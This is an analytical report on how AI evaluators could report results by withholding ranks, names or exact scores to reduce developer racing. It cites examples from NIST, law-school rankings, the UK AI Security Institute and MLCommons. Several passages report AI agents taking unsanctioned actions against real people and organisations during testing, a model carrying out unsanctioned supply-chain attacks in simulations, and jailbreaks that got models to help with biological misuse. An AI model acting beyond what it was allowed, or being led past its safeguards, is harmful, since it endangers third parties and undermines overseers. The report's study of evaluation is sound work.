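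NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which tests search systems, has participants sign an agreement that prohibits advertisements based on the results and press releases to national or international media. Participants may not compare themselves with other named teams on individual tests, and any other comparison needs a statistical significance test. Organisations that want access to the archive of past results must also sign, so the restrictions apply to some that never took part.

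The organisers say they want to keep the conference "pre-competitive". In a separate statement, TREC explains that customers may misinterpret results from different teams. A company may enter a research prototype instead of the product it sells, or deliberately weaken one part of its system to study another. The rules therefore protect the accuracy of the information as well as the conference's pre-competitive character.

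NIST does sometimes publish rankings. For a speaker recognition challenge that began in 2020, it published a leaderboard of 33 teams but banned them from advertising their places. The leading team's error cost was 0.068 and the runner-up's was 0.070. The table also gave each system's equal error rate, which is its error rate when it is set so that its miss and false-alarm rates are equal. The eighth-place team had the best result on that measure, which the official winner would have had no reason to mention in an advertisement.

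Rules like these could help an AI evaluator by limiting what developers can tell customers and investors who cannot check a claim to be number one. A ban on advertising ranks lets the evaluator publish every score while making it harder for a developer to profit from a one-point lead. However, the NIST rules bind only organisations that sign them, and there seems to be no study of whether they have reduced competition. TREC says it cannot take responsibility for claims that breach its agreement. The threat of exclusion may also do little to deter a large AI company, since an evaluation that leaves out a leading system loses much of its value.

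### How others rebuild the list

An evaluator's decision not to rank developers can have little effect if another organisation ranks them anyway. Law schools had this problem when they tried to leave the U.S. News ranking. Yale and Harvard withdrew on November 16, 2022, and others followed within days. TaxProf Blog's *Updated U.S. News Law School Rankings Boycott Scorecard* (2023) counted 28 schools in the boycott by January 19.

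U.S. News answered that it would still rank nearly 200 law schools whether or not they cooperated, Higher Ed Dive reported. It could do so because law schools must give much of the same information to the American Bar Association, which publishes it. Jens David Ohlin, the dean of Cornell's law school, thought the rankings distorted academic decisions but kept his school in them. He told students that U.S. News was a journalistic enterprise and that "they don't need anyone's permission, including mine", according to ABA Journal's *Which law schools are now boycotting US News rankings*.

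The boycott changed how the magazine ranked schools. It switched to the public data and promised more detailed profiles to schools that answered its survey, according to 2Civility's *U.S. News & World Report Amends Law School Rankings Amid Boycott*. It also stopped counting student debt and spending per student, as TaxProf Blog's *Defending Its Rankings, U.S. News Takes Aim at Top Law Schools* notes. The dean of the University of Georgia's law school said that the ranking had drawn attention to the low debts of the school's graduates. The ranking therefore survived but left out debt, which most applicants would want to know about. If an AI evaluator withholds data, others could similarly rank the developers on whatever figures are left.

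Companies that combine AI test results already have an audience. Artificial Analysis runs the nine tests in its index itself, including several written by other organisations, so it doesn't need an evaluator's published scores if it can buy access to the models and use the test. Epoch AI, a research group, also puts models from different developers on a single scale, with a margin of error for each. Combining results is getting easier too. In February 2026, the EvalEval Coalition launched Every Eval Ever, a project that collects results scattered across papers, leaderboards and blog posts. The project has good reason to do this because scattered results are hard to compare, but a common format would also save people who compile rankings most of the effort.

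A reader could rebuild a ranking of the six fictional developers in about a minute. Suppose the evaluator stops publishing overall scores and reports coding and science separately, with 250 tasks in each. It lists the developers in random order, because their letters happen to follow their ranks and an alphabetical list would reveal the ranking. It publishes only the first three columns of this table.

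| Developer | Coding | Science | Rebuilt with equal weights | Rebuilt with 60% on science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 66% | 60% | 63.0 (4th) | 62.4 (4th) |
| A | 76% | 66% | 71.0 (1st) | 70.0 (2nd) |
| F | 38% | 44% | 41.0 (6th) | 41.6 (6th) |
| B | 66% | 74% | 70.0 (2nd) | 70.8 (1st) |
| E | 54% | 50% | 52.0 (5th) | 51.6 (5th) |
| C | 62% | 66% | 64.0 (3rd) | 64.4 (3rd) |

Readers can make their own ranking by averaging the two columns and sorting the results, but the winner depends on how they weight the columns. A comes first if coding counts for more than about 44 per cent of the total, and B comes first if it counts for less. As long as both subjects count for something, no choice of weights puts C or D above A or B. The unranked table therefore shows most of what readers can safely conclude about the order, without ranking A against B.

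The lead in a real index can be just as sensitive to the weights. Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by one point in the Artificial Analysis index, but GPT-6 Astra was better at science. It scored 63 and 72 per cent on the two science tests, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59 and 61. Under the weights in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, that puts GPT-6 Astra about 7 points ahead in science overall. If science counted for roughly a third of the index instead of a quarter, the two models would be about level. This estimate is approximate because the company rounds its scores and GPT-6 Astra's physics result came from a different effort setting.

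An evaluator that refuses to choose weights leaves the choice to aggregators. If several aggregators choose different weights, A and B may each come first on some list, and first place on any one list is worth less. If one aggregator dominates, as U.S. News did in law school rankings, developers will compete to score well under its weights, and the original evaluator will have given up its influence over which capabilities they pursue.

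Developers can also rebuild part of the ranking themselves. In *Strategic Disclosure*, Luca and Smith (2014) examined which rankings 240 business schools displayed on their MBA websites. Top schools were the least likely to display their ranks, and mid-ranked schools were the most likely. Schools that did badly in U.S. News were more likely to mention a certificate from another publisher, the Princeton Review. AI developers already choose which benchmarks to highlight when they announce a model. Without an official ranking, B could truthfully announce that it is "first in science" and A that it is "first in coding".

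### Whether extra effort is enough

Even a partial fall in the value of first place can reduce the effort developers put into winning it. In the earlier example of benchmark tuning, each extra point cost $1 million, first place was worth $6 million more than second, and B gave up once A had spent $5 million. If some customers never see a rebuilt list, first place is worth less, and B gives up sooner.

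| Share of first place's value that remains | Value of first place over second | A's spending when B gives up |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $6 million | $5 million |
| 50% | $3 million | $2 million |
| 25% | $1.5 million | $0.5 million |
| 15% | $0.9 million | nothing |

In this example, halving the value of first place cuts A's spending by 60 per cent. Spending stops once first place is worth less than the $1 million it costs B to overtake. Above that level, B can always start the cycle again, but the developers waste less money on it. Investment in real capability, which pays off even without a ranking, would probably fall by much less.

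The share of a ranking's effect that remains without an official ranked list seems to vary widely between real cases. When the colleges that Luca and Smith studied were listed alphabetically, rank apparently had no effect. In Wales, Burgess and colleagues searched for websites that had replaced the official tables and found none, although each school's results were still available. U.S. News, however, kept ranking law schools despite their boycott. The important difference seems to be whether someone with a large audience compiles the ranking for everyone else. U.S. News already had readers and could get most of its data from one source, whereas a Welsh parent who wanted a league table had to look up the schools one by one.

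General AI capability looks much more like the law school case. Buyers already know where to find a ranking of the main models, so most of the pressure would probably remain if one evaluator stopped ranking its results. Leaving out the ranking is more promising for a specialised test with private questions. Cognition, the coding company behind one of the tests in the Artificial Analysis index, keeps its tasks private, and others can run the test only with its permission. A government body testing models for help with biological weapons could refuse to share its questions. It could also make developers agree, as NIST does, not to advertise how they ranked.

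Even without a ranked list, anyone can sort published results that include names and exact scores. The UK's AI Security Institute avoided this by publishing overall trends instead. An evaluator that wants to publish separate results for each system without letting others rank the developers has to withhold the names or the exact scores.

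## Withholding the names of developers

Anonymised reporting means publishing results for AI systems without saying who made them. An evaluator can replace each name with a label, so that readers see every score but not whose it is. Or it can combine the results, so that readers see only the overall trend. The UK's AI Security Institute has done both. It has also published results for named models, including comparisons between rival developers.

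### Colour names and trend lines

In April 2024 the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, tested a group of publicly available models, according to its *Fourth progress report*. In May it published results for five of them in *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* and called the models Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow.

Readers could compare the five models in some detail. Purple and Blue completed 20 to 40 per cent of the computer tasks that would take an expert less than an hour, and Green completed less than 10 per cent. On more than 600 chemistry and biology questions, most of the models did about as well as human experts, but Yellow gave incomplete answers more often. The testers also asked harmful questions that a model should refuse. Green complied with up to 28 per cent of one private set even when the testers didn't try to trick it. When they used simple attacks, all four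 models in this part of the study complied with almost every question at least once in five attempts.

The post gives no reason for the colours. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) pointed out that outsiders didn't know the models' names or whether the institute had tested the latest versions. The institute declined to say which companies' models it had tested, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*.

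In a statement that February, the AI Safety Institute (2024) said it would publish a selection of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national security information. It would also keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation of the tests. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains that the institute's staff use code names for the main AI companies to protect information outside the testing team. Commercial confidentiality could therefore explain the colours, but neither document makes that connection.

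The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on tests of more than 30 systems. Many of its charts show the best result so far as a stepped line, which rises only when a new model beats all the earlier ones. The best models completed less than 5 per cent of software tasks that would take a person at least an hour in late 2023, and more than 40 per cent by mid-2025. A few charts show individual models without naming them.

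The institute said it wanted to illustrate broad trends, not to "benchmark or compare specific models or developers". The UK government said it published the report to improve transparency and public understanding. None of these documents mentions reducing racing as an aim. If the format did reduce racing, the institute's statements suggest that this was a side effect.

### The institute's named results

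The institute seems to have used names when it reported on a particular model and left them out when it described the whole field, rather than simply moving from anonymous results to named ones. *Updates on AISI's work* lists posts on evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, both of which the institute carried out with its US counterpart. It published another named study, of three Claude models, only three weeks before the anonymous *Trends Report*.

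*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, compares how far named models from rival developers got through a simulated attack on a company network. Anthropic's Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish the whole attack, in 3 of its 10 attempts. The post gives no reason for naming the models.

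OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon followed. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives the institute's results for expert-level hacking tasks as 71.4 per cent for GPT-5.5, 68.6 for Mythos Preview, 52.4 for GPT-5.4 and 48.6 for Claude Opus 4.7. These scores amount to a leaderboard, but the top two are only 2.8 points apart. The institute's suite had 95 tasks at four levels of difficulty, and even a pass-or-fail test that used all 95 would give each score a standard error of nearly 5 points. In its April post, the institute had given Mythos Preview 73 per cent on expert-level tasks, which would have put it ahead of GPT-5.5, though the tasks or settings may have differed.

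The ranking soon changed again. In May, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the network attack in 6 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5, and had completed a second simulation that no model had solved before. The institute said it tracks the rate of progress to help governments prepare, which would not require naming developers. The press was more interested in who came first, as the title of The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* shows.

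The institute gave a clearer reason for openness in August, after some AI agents it was testing had acted against real people and organisations on the internet. Its *Incident Report* explains that the institute disclosed the episode so that others could learn from it. The institute had run seven models 122 times. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35. The post does not name the other five models, which took no such action in their 44 runs, so readers could not tell which developers' models had behaved well.

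In a post on September 28, the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks tamper with software that other people rely on. The institute's summary gives no reason for naming the model. It compares GPT-6 Astra only with its predecessors, so readers can see that OpenAI's models have got worse in this respect but not whether they are better or worse than Anthropic's. An evaluator could use the same kind of comparison for capabilities, though readers could still combine several such posts to rank the developers.

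### Why MLCommons left out the names

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers that builds AI benchmarks, also anonymised the systems in its first AI safety benchmark. Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, reported results for 13 openly available models from 11 providers. They wrote that the benchmark was preliminary and "should not be used to assess the safety of AI systems". They released it to explain their approach and get comments, not to draw attention to any model's strengths or weaknesses.

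The researchers' own checks support this caution. The benchmark used another AI model to decide whether each answer was safe. Human annotators reviewed 660 answers that this model had marked as unsafe and agreed with it on only 358, so a developer named as having an unsafe system could reasonably have objected.

MLCommons now removes names from reports on benchmarks still in development. It applied this policy to a later test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Of the 39 unnamed text models tested, 35 received lower grades under attack. MLCommons warned that the automated judge was not yet accurate enough for high-stakes decisions, and planned public leaderboards with names for version 1.0. Its finished safety benchmark already has public results for each system.

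For MLCommons, then, anonymity is a protection against unreliable measurements. This is a good reason to withhold names, but only until the test works well. An evaluator that wants to reduce racing would have a stronger reason to withhold them after that point, because developers have more to gain from competing over a test that people trust.

### What readers still learn

The two anonymous formats preserve different information.

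| What a reader can learn | Names and scores | Scores under colour names | Best-so-far line |
|---|---|---|---|
| How capable the best system is | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How fast the best result is improving | If the evaluator repeats the test | If the evaluator repeats the test | Yes |
| How far apart the systems are | Yes | Yes | No |
| Which system to buy | Yes | No | No |
| Whose safeguards are weak | Yes, if tested | No | No |

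The line may be enough for a government preparing for more capable hackers. It was enough for the institute to estimate in 2025 that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling about every eight months. The official in the fictional example needs more than the line, which would show only A's score of 71 per cent. Colour names would show that four of the six systems score above 60 per cent, but not which four.

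Customers lose the most when developers' names are withheld. If the report replaces the names with colours, a customer choosing between B and D can see that some systems are much better than others, so it is worth trying several, but the report doesn't help them choose. Anonymity could reduce racing mainly because customers and investors cannot reward A for its one-point lead if this test is their only source of information. Like leaving out the ranking, anonymity is likely to work best for specialised tests with private questions.

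Anonymity has less effect on what developers know about each other. Developers usually know their own scores (the institute sent each one detailed findings about its model in 2024), so B can find its own row in a table that replaces names with colours and see that somebody is one point ahead. In the race models, how many precautions a developer takes depends on the size of the gap, not on the rival's name. B's managers might also care about coming second even if nobody outside the company finds out, as people in the workplace and laboratory experiments reacted to ranks that carried no reward.

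The line reveals less, because B can see that it is one point behind the best result, but A learns only that it leads, not by how much. In the 2013 race model, if A knew the size of its lead, its precautions would depend on it. Hiding close rivals from the leader could therefore make a close race safer, but it could also make a leader with a large advantage more anxious than it needs to be.

Both formats still show how fast the whole field is moving. A steep trend line could lead investors to put more money into the industry even without developers' names on it.

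### The loss of accountability

In 2024, a business using one of the five tested models could not find out whether its model was Green, which answered up to 28 per cent of a set of harmful questions without being tricked. Green's developer could fix the problem privately, but no customer, journalist or member of parliament could ask it why the problem was there. The developers of the better models got no credit, because the public could not tell them apart from Green's developer.

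The *Trends Report* has the same problem on a larger scale. The AI Security Institute found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested, but some safeguards were much harder to defeat. An expert took 10 minutes to get one model to help with biological misuse and more than 7 hours with another, released six months later. The institute attributed such differences mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences, and it found almost no relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to attack. Weak safeguards are therefore largely a company's own choice, which is a strong reason to name the company publicly.

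The report does name developers when it describes progress. It credits OpenAI and Anthropic with two improved safety techniques, but does not name the providers whose recent systems were vulnerable to basic, widely available jailbreaks. The institute may have had good reasons for this, since naming a poorly defended model could help attackers choose a target. But it means the report publicly credits a few companies without publicly criticizing any.

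The institute named the models when it disclosed its July testing incident in August, and the same day Axios named both companies in its headline, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Such press attention could push a developer to improve its safeguards. If the institute had used colour names instead, reporters would not have known which companies to question.

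Anonymity also makes the evaluator harder to check, because other researchers can't repeat the test on the same model. In an October 2024 post, the institute listed independent verification of companies' claims as one of the main benefits of outside testing. The public can't use anonymous results to verify those claims, because nobody can compare a company's claim about its model with the score for Purple. The number of models is also slightly uncertain, because the October post refers to results for four models and the May post covers five.

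These costs are greatest for safeguard results, where public pressure could do some good. There is a better case for leaving names out of capability scores, because part of the pressure this removes is pressure to race.

### Working out who is who

Readers may be able to recover the names. Re-identification means working out which developer stands behind an anonymised result. Suppose the evaluator of the six fictional developers publishes all six scores under colour names. The first colour could belong to any of six developers, the second to any of the remaining five, and so on, which gives

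6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 720

possible assignments. But a reader who has seen the developers' scores on a similar public test can rule out nearly all of them. F scores around 41 per cent and E around 52, so their rows are obvious. A and B score close to 70, and C and D score close to 63. If the public scores are accurate to within the usual error, a reader can confuse only A with B and C with D. That leaves 2 × 2, or 4, assignments.

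Some uncertainty remains, but it could easily be lost. Suppose a rival runs its own test of 500 similar tasks and matches the two lists in order of score. If the developers' true scores are those in the example, the rival will place A and B correctly only about 54 per cent of the time. It will place both pairs correctly 29 per cent of the time, slightly more than the 25 per cent expected from picking one of the four assignments at random.

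Adding detail makes an anonymous table more informative but removes most of this protection. If the evaluator reports coding and science separately, as in the earlier table, A is 10 points better at coding and B is 8 points better at science. A rival that compares the systems on this difference will match A and B correctly more than 99 per cent of the time, and C and D about 90 per cent of the time. An evaluator could use new colours for each subject, but then readers could not see whether the most capable system also has the weakest safeguards.

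Public test questions make it easier still to match anonymous results to systems, because a rival can give a named system the same test. In the institute's 2024 study, 95 of the 105 hacking challenges were public, as was the software used to run the evaluations. The institute kept the models' identities partly protected by never saying which models it had tested. Five colour labels can be matched to five known models in 120 ways, but if the five could be any of eight plausible models, there are 6,720 ways.

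The 13 models in the MLCommons study would have been easier to identify. All were openly available, and Vidgen and colleagues published their prompts, test software and settings. They also disclosed when the models were released and which company's service they used to run them. Anyone with enough computing time could have tested the likely candidates and compared the results. Three models would have remained indistinguishable from one another because they had the worst grade in every category.

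A best-so-far line has no labels to match to developers, but readers can still use its dates to identify the leader. Suppose the six developers release their systems two months apart, in the order F, E, D, B, C, A. The line starts at 41 per cent and rises to 52, 63 and 70. It stays flat when C is released with a score of 64, then rises to 71 with A. Anyone who knows the release dates can name the system behind each step and see that A has overtaken B. Only C's score can't be read from the line, because C never held the lead.

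Readers can use the same method on the charts in the *Trends Report*, because the time axes show when each model was first released. The method is less reliable when several developers release models within a few weeks of each other. An evaluator could make it harder to use by plotting one value for every six months, but the charts would then take longer to show changes in pace. The institute itself named many models four months after the report, in the April post on Mythos Preview, which has a chart of hacking results going back to November 2022.

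### Developers who name themselves

A developer that does well has a reason to give up its anonymity. If A announces that it is Purple, it gets most of the publicity that a ranked list would have given it. The announcement also identifies B to any reader who had narrowed the top two rows to A and B. If C then identifies itself, all six names are known, although four of the developers have said nothing.

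Once customers notice that only the better developers identify themselves, they may also assume the worst about the rest. E then has a reason to identify itself so that nobody confuses it with F. Developers may not go this far, however. Among the business schools that Luca and Smith studied, the top ones were the least likely to advertise their ranks, presumably because applicants already knew they were good. A mid-ranked developer with an unexpectedly strong result may be the most eager to announce it.

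Developers could restore some accountability by voluntarily identifying themselves. The developer whose model resisted an expert attacker for more than 7 hours could tell its customers, who could then ask other developers how long their models had lasted. The developer of the model that lasted 10 minutes would have strong reasons not to answer, but being asked might make its silence uncomfortable.

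An evaluator could prevent this by making developers promise not to reveal which label is theirs, but this would also stop those with good safeguards from reporting their results. A ban like NIST's on comparisons with named rivals would be less strict, but B could still publish its 70 per cent score beside the anonymous table, which would show readers that it came second.

False claims are harder to deal with. If A and B both say they are Purple, the evaluator can let a false claim stand or correct it. If it denied B's claim, it would confirm that B is one of the other colours and make A's claim more believable.

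## Reporting bands instead of exact scores

An evaluator can also name every developer but coarsen the scores, which means replacing exact scores with a small number of bands or grades. Suppose the evaluator of the six fictional developers uses three bands: 60 per cent and over, 45 to 59, and under 45. A, B, C and D fall in the top band, E in the middle and F in the bottom. Journalists cannot see that A beat B, but they can still ask F's managers about a poor result, which they could not do if the evaluator had replaced the developers' names with colours.

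### What readers lose

In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell worked out when one source of information is better than another for everyone who might use it. His result implies that exact scores are at least as useful as bands for any decision, because a reader who has the scores can sort them into bands and decide just as someone with only the bands would. He also showed that if one report can't be produced by merging or blurring the results in another, the first is more useful for some decision. Two sets of bands with different edges usually give different information, so each suits some readers better.

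A coarser report can also be just as useful as the full one. One band starts at 60, so the official can fully answer their question from the bands alone.

Information theory measures what the other readers lose. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If someone picks a developer at random, a banded report removes on average

H = Σₖ pₖ × log₂(1/pₖ)

bits of uncertainty about its place, where pₖ is the share of developers in band k. On a ranked list each developer has a place of its own, so every share is 1/6 and the total is log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits. With the three bands the shares are 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6, which gives 0.39 + 0.43 + 0.43, or 1.25 bits. The official's question splits the developers four to two and needs 0.92 bits, all of which survive.

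| Format | Bits | Who is above 60%? | Is B clearly ahead of D? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ranking with scores | 2.58 | Yes | Yes |
| Four bands, with edges at 67, 60 and 45 | 1.92 | Yes | Yes |
| Three bands, with edges at 60 and 45 | 1.25 | Yes | No |
| Above or below 60 | 0.92 | Yes | No |
| Above or below 67 | 0.92 | No | Yes |

The last two formats carry the same number of bits, but one is useless to the official and the other to a customer choosing between B and D. The bit count includes distinctions that nobody needs or that the test didn't really establish. The three bands remove 1.33 bits, all of which concern the order of the top four. This hides B's 7-point lead over D, which the customer needs, and A's 1-point lead over B, which is mostly noise. A fourth band starting at 67 would separate B from D while keeping A and B in the same band.

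The official does lose useful information if the true score matters more than the measured one. D has an 8 per cent chance of having a true score below 60, while A has almost none, but they look identical in the top band. An official who would retest doubtful cases needs to know that D is one of them. The evaluator could mark D's grade as borderline, but this would also tell everyone that D is near the bottom of the band.

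Blackwell's result assumes that the format does not affect which systems can be reported on, but it may when developers can refuse to take part. Harbaugh and Rasmusen show in *Coarse Grades* that coarse grades can leave the public better informed because they encourage applicants of middling quality to seek certification. D might refuse to have its 63 published beside A's 71 but agree to be listed as "60 and over", and a vague result for D is more useful than none. This matters mainly for unreleased systems, since an evaluator can usually buy access to released ones.

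The result also depends on readers using all the information they get. American refrigerators carry a detailed label showing energy costs, and the efficient ones also carry the simple Energy Star logo. The logo may help some buyers pay attention to energy use, but *How consumers respond to product certification and the value of energy information* (Houde, 2018) found that it may discourage others from working through the more accurate label. A busy customer might likewise learn more from a grade than from a table of nine test scores, although publishing the grade alone would deprive a careful customer of some information.

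### Where the pressure moves

B can take first place on the ranked list by solving six more tasks. When results are reported in bands, B is already in the top band, so solving six more tasks would not change its published result. B may still want a better system for its customers.

E's position changes the most. Solving 40 more tasks would bring it to 60 per cent and, on a banded list, give it the same grade as A. A ranked list would still place it fifth, 3 points behind D.

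D's developer has a grade to protect. D is 15 tasks above the 60-point cutoff, and on a fresh test of the same size it would fall below the cutoff about one time in six by chance alone. It would then share a grade with E, which scored 11 points lower on the first test. A and B would swap places on a ranked list more often, in over a third of fresh tests, but losing first place to a nearly equal system is a smaller change than dropping a band. Bands produce fewer false movements than ranks do, but each one is larger. Colleges that fell past the page break after the top 50 in the U.S. News guide had a similar problem.

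Bands hide the gap between two rivals in the same band, though rivals that can test each other's systems will know it anyway. Bands probably affect rewards more than they affect what rivals know. A small lead brings no extra reward within a band but a large one across its edge, so the contest becomes less decisive for A and B, which share a band, and more decisive for D and E, which are on opposite sides of an edge.

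This arrangement will not last if capabilities rise quickly. If every system gained 20 points in a year, F would score 61 and all six developers would be in the top band, so readers could not see any differences between them. The evaluator would have to add a band, perhaps starting at 80. The first developer to reach it would visibly be in first place until another joined it.

### Whether bands make competitors try harder

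Economists have studied bands mostly as a way to get more effort out of people. Dubey and Geanakoplos (2010), in *Grading exams*, consider students who care about their class rank and conclude that letter grades often motivate them better than exact marks. When abilities differ widely, the best scheme with fixed grade boundaries is always coarse, and it awards fewer A's than there are top-quality students.

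A hypothetical example with two students shows how this can happen. The strong student scores 75 without working, and either 80 or 90 with equal probability after working. The weak student scores 50 without working and 60 after working. Each student gets +1 for finishing above the other, −1 for finishing below and 0 for a tie. With exact marks, the strong student always wins, so neither has a reason to work. Now suppose the teacher gives an A for 85 or more, a B for 55 to 84 and a C for anything less.

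| Student | Format | Average payoff from working | Payoff from not working | Gain from working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Exact marks | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Weak | Exact marks | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Strong | Letter grades | +0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Weak | Letter grades | −0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |

The payoffs are for the case where the other student works. The strong student now has to work to have any chance of ranking above the weak one, and the weak one can tie half the time by working. If the effort lowers each student's payoff by less than 0.5, both work. The weak student is in a similar position to E, which cannot catch A but can share a grade with it.

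*Contests for Status* (Moldovanu, Sela and Shi, 2007) reaches a different conclusion using the same measure of status, which is the number of contestants in lower bands minus the number in higher ones. This measure gives the following values for the six developers.

| Developer | Ranked list | Three bands |
|---|---|---|
| A | +5 | +2 |
| B | +3 | +2 |
| C | +1 | +2 |
| D | −1 | +2 |
| E | −3 | −3 |
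| F | −5 | −5 |

B gains 2 units of status by passing A on the ranked list, but nothing when scores are reported in bands. E's gain from the next step up rises from 2 on the ranked list to 5 with bands. Status across all contestants always adds up to zero, so a designer can change where contestants can gain it but can't increase the total.

In their model, contestants know their own ability but not anyone else's, and effort costs able contestants less. Moldovanu and colleagues prove that with n contestants in k bands, the expected total effort is

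Σᵢ (rᵢ₊₁ − rᵢ₋₁) × (n − rᵢ) × a(rᵢ)

where rᵢ is the number of contestants in the lowest i bands, a(rᵢ) is the average ability of the contestant who ranks rᵢ-th from the bottom, and the sum runs over the k − 1 edges between bands. If abilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a(rᵢ) is rᵢ/(n + 1). Six contestants then produce the following.

| How the six are divided, from the top | Expected total effort |
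|---|---|
| Six separate ranks | 10.0 |
| Three and three | 7.7 |
| Four, one and one | 7.1 |
| Four and two | 6.9 |
| The winner and everyone else | 4.3 |

The evaluator's three bands correspond to the third row, where total effort is 29 per cent lower than with exact ranks. The remaining effort is concentrated at the edge of the top band.

Moldovanu and colleagues find that exact ranks produce the most effort for a wide class of ability distributions in which outstanding talent is fairly common. For the same class, the best scheme with two bands produces at least half as much effort. Putting the winner in one band and everyone else in another produces the most effort only when talent is rare enough. In every case, the arrangement that produces the most effort puts one contestant alone at the top. An evaluator that wants less competition among the leaders should therefore make the top band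 wide.

Luck may weaken that advice. In *Status classification by lottery contests*, where effort only improves contestants' odds, effort is highest when higher bands hold more people than lower ones. So a top band of four contestants above two bands of one each could be fairly close to what a designer who wanted more effort would choose.

In Moldovanu and colleagues' model, each band has a fixed number of places, whereas an evaluator who draws a line at 60 per cent admits everyone who reaches it. Dubey and Geanakoplos allow fixed lines and scores that depend partly on luck, which is more realistic for AI tests. But their case for coarse grades is strongest when abilities are far apart, and the leading AI developers are close together. The models suggest that a wide top band would ease the competition between A and B and might prompt E to try harder. In all of them, contestants want only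 status, but a developer that also sells its product has other reasons to improve, so the percentages would be smaller in practice.

### Crowding at the edge

Refrigerator makers provide unusually clear evidence of how companies respond to a threshold. To carry the Energy Star label, a refrigerator had to use at least 10 per cent less electricity than the legal maximum for its type. The US Environmental Protection Agency raised the requirement to 15 per cent in January 2004 and to 20 per cent in April 2008. In *Bunching with the Stars*, Houde (2022) collected efficiency data on the full-size models on the American market from 2003 to 2011.

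The models fell into two clusters, one just meeting the legal standard and the other just meeting the label's requirement. Few did better than the label required unless the agency had announced a stricter requirement. Each time the requirement changed, the second cluster moved with it. The agency gave a year's notice. Manufacturers brought out models that met the new requirement within that year and dropped old ones after it took effect. At one large retailer, 1,193 of the 2,752 models on sale in 2008 lost their label that April.

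The same manufacturers tended to sell both kinds, so the clusters do not simply reflect good and bad companies. Houde estimates that the label raised a refrigerator's price by 1 to 6 per cent. In 2010 the agency withdrew the label from 21 models because of faulty tests. In a 2013 draft of *Bunching with the Stars*, Houde found that the manufacturers' suggested prices for the affected models in the sample fell by 4.5 per cent, although the refrigerators had not changed. The models also had to display corrected energy costs, which may explain part of the fall.

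According to the draft, Energy Star began covering refrigerators in 1997, but the range of models on sale in 1999 was much the same as in 1995, presumably because manufacturers did not yet think that buyers cared about the label. The draft also reports that every clothes washer the main retailers offered in late 2012 qualified for the label, several by a wide margin. A new grade from a little-known AI evaluator might similarly have no effect at first, and even a popular grade would not necessarily keep every developer at the threshold.

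Schools can get more pupils over a pass mark by focusing their teaching on those near it. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 judged American schools largely by how many of their pupils reached a pass mark. Neal and Schanzenbach, in *Left Behind by Design* (2010), studied the test scores of fifth-graders in Chicago after that law and after a similar city reform in 1996. Pupils in the middle of the range, whom extra help could lift over the mark, improved in reading and mathematics. The weakest pupils did not improve, and the evidence for the strongest was mixed. The Welsh results suggest that schools do not always respond this way.

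Bands would probably lead AI developers to push scores just over an edge more often than to stop improving once past it. A refrigerator maker saves money by stopping at the label's requirement, but a developer whose system scores 61 per cent can still sell further improvements to its customers. A developer at 58 per cent has a strong reason to gain two more points, and tuning is the easiest way to do it. Readers might then see several systems just above 60 that are no better than E's would be after a few weeks of practice on similar questions.

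### Scores too close to separate

Even evaluators who are not concerned about racing have a statistical reason to report bands. Exact scores of 71 and 70 encourage readers to treat the one-point lead as real when it may be due to chance. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) examined the top ten entries in a Kaggle contest to predict the quality of photographs. On a separate set of 8,400 test items, after correcting for multiple comparisons, only the eighth- and ninth-place entries differed significantly from the winner.

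Fixed bands deal with this problem only partly. They hide the difference between 71 and 70, but they turn the equally uncertain difference between 60 and 59 into a change of grade. Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, has no fixed edges. It requires an improvement to reach a minimum size before anybody sees it:

1. A contestant submits a new entry, and the organiser scores it privately.
2. If the score beats the contestant's published best by more than a set step, the organiser publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of the step.
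3. Otherwise the organiser publishes the old best again.

Suppose the step is 2 points and B's published score is 70. B submits versions that score 70.8, 71.5 and 72.6. The first two leave the published score at 70, and B does not learn that the second was better than the first. The third raises the published score to 72.

Blum and Hardt designed the method to stop contestants from learning the answers through their scores. On an ordinary leaderboard, a contestant who knows none of the answers to a set of yes-or-no questions can submit random guesses, keep the submissions that score above 50 per cent, and combine them by majority vote. The vote adds up their small advantages over chance, so the contestant gets a good score but does no better than guessing on new questions.

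On a leaderboard that reports five decimal places, the false gain grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so going from 10 to 1,000 multiplies it by ten. The guaranteed limit on the Ladder's error grows only with the cube root of the logarithm of that number, so the same increase multiplies it by about 1.4. Very little real information was lost when Blum and Hardt re-ran 1,785 real submissions to the photo contest through the Ladder. Two of the top ten changed places in the final ranking, and three did in the public one.

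They also give a version that calculates the step from the results. A new entry must beat the old one by at least one standard error of the difference between their scores, calculated question by question. For A and B, that was about 2 points.

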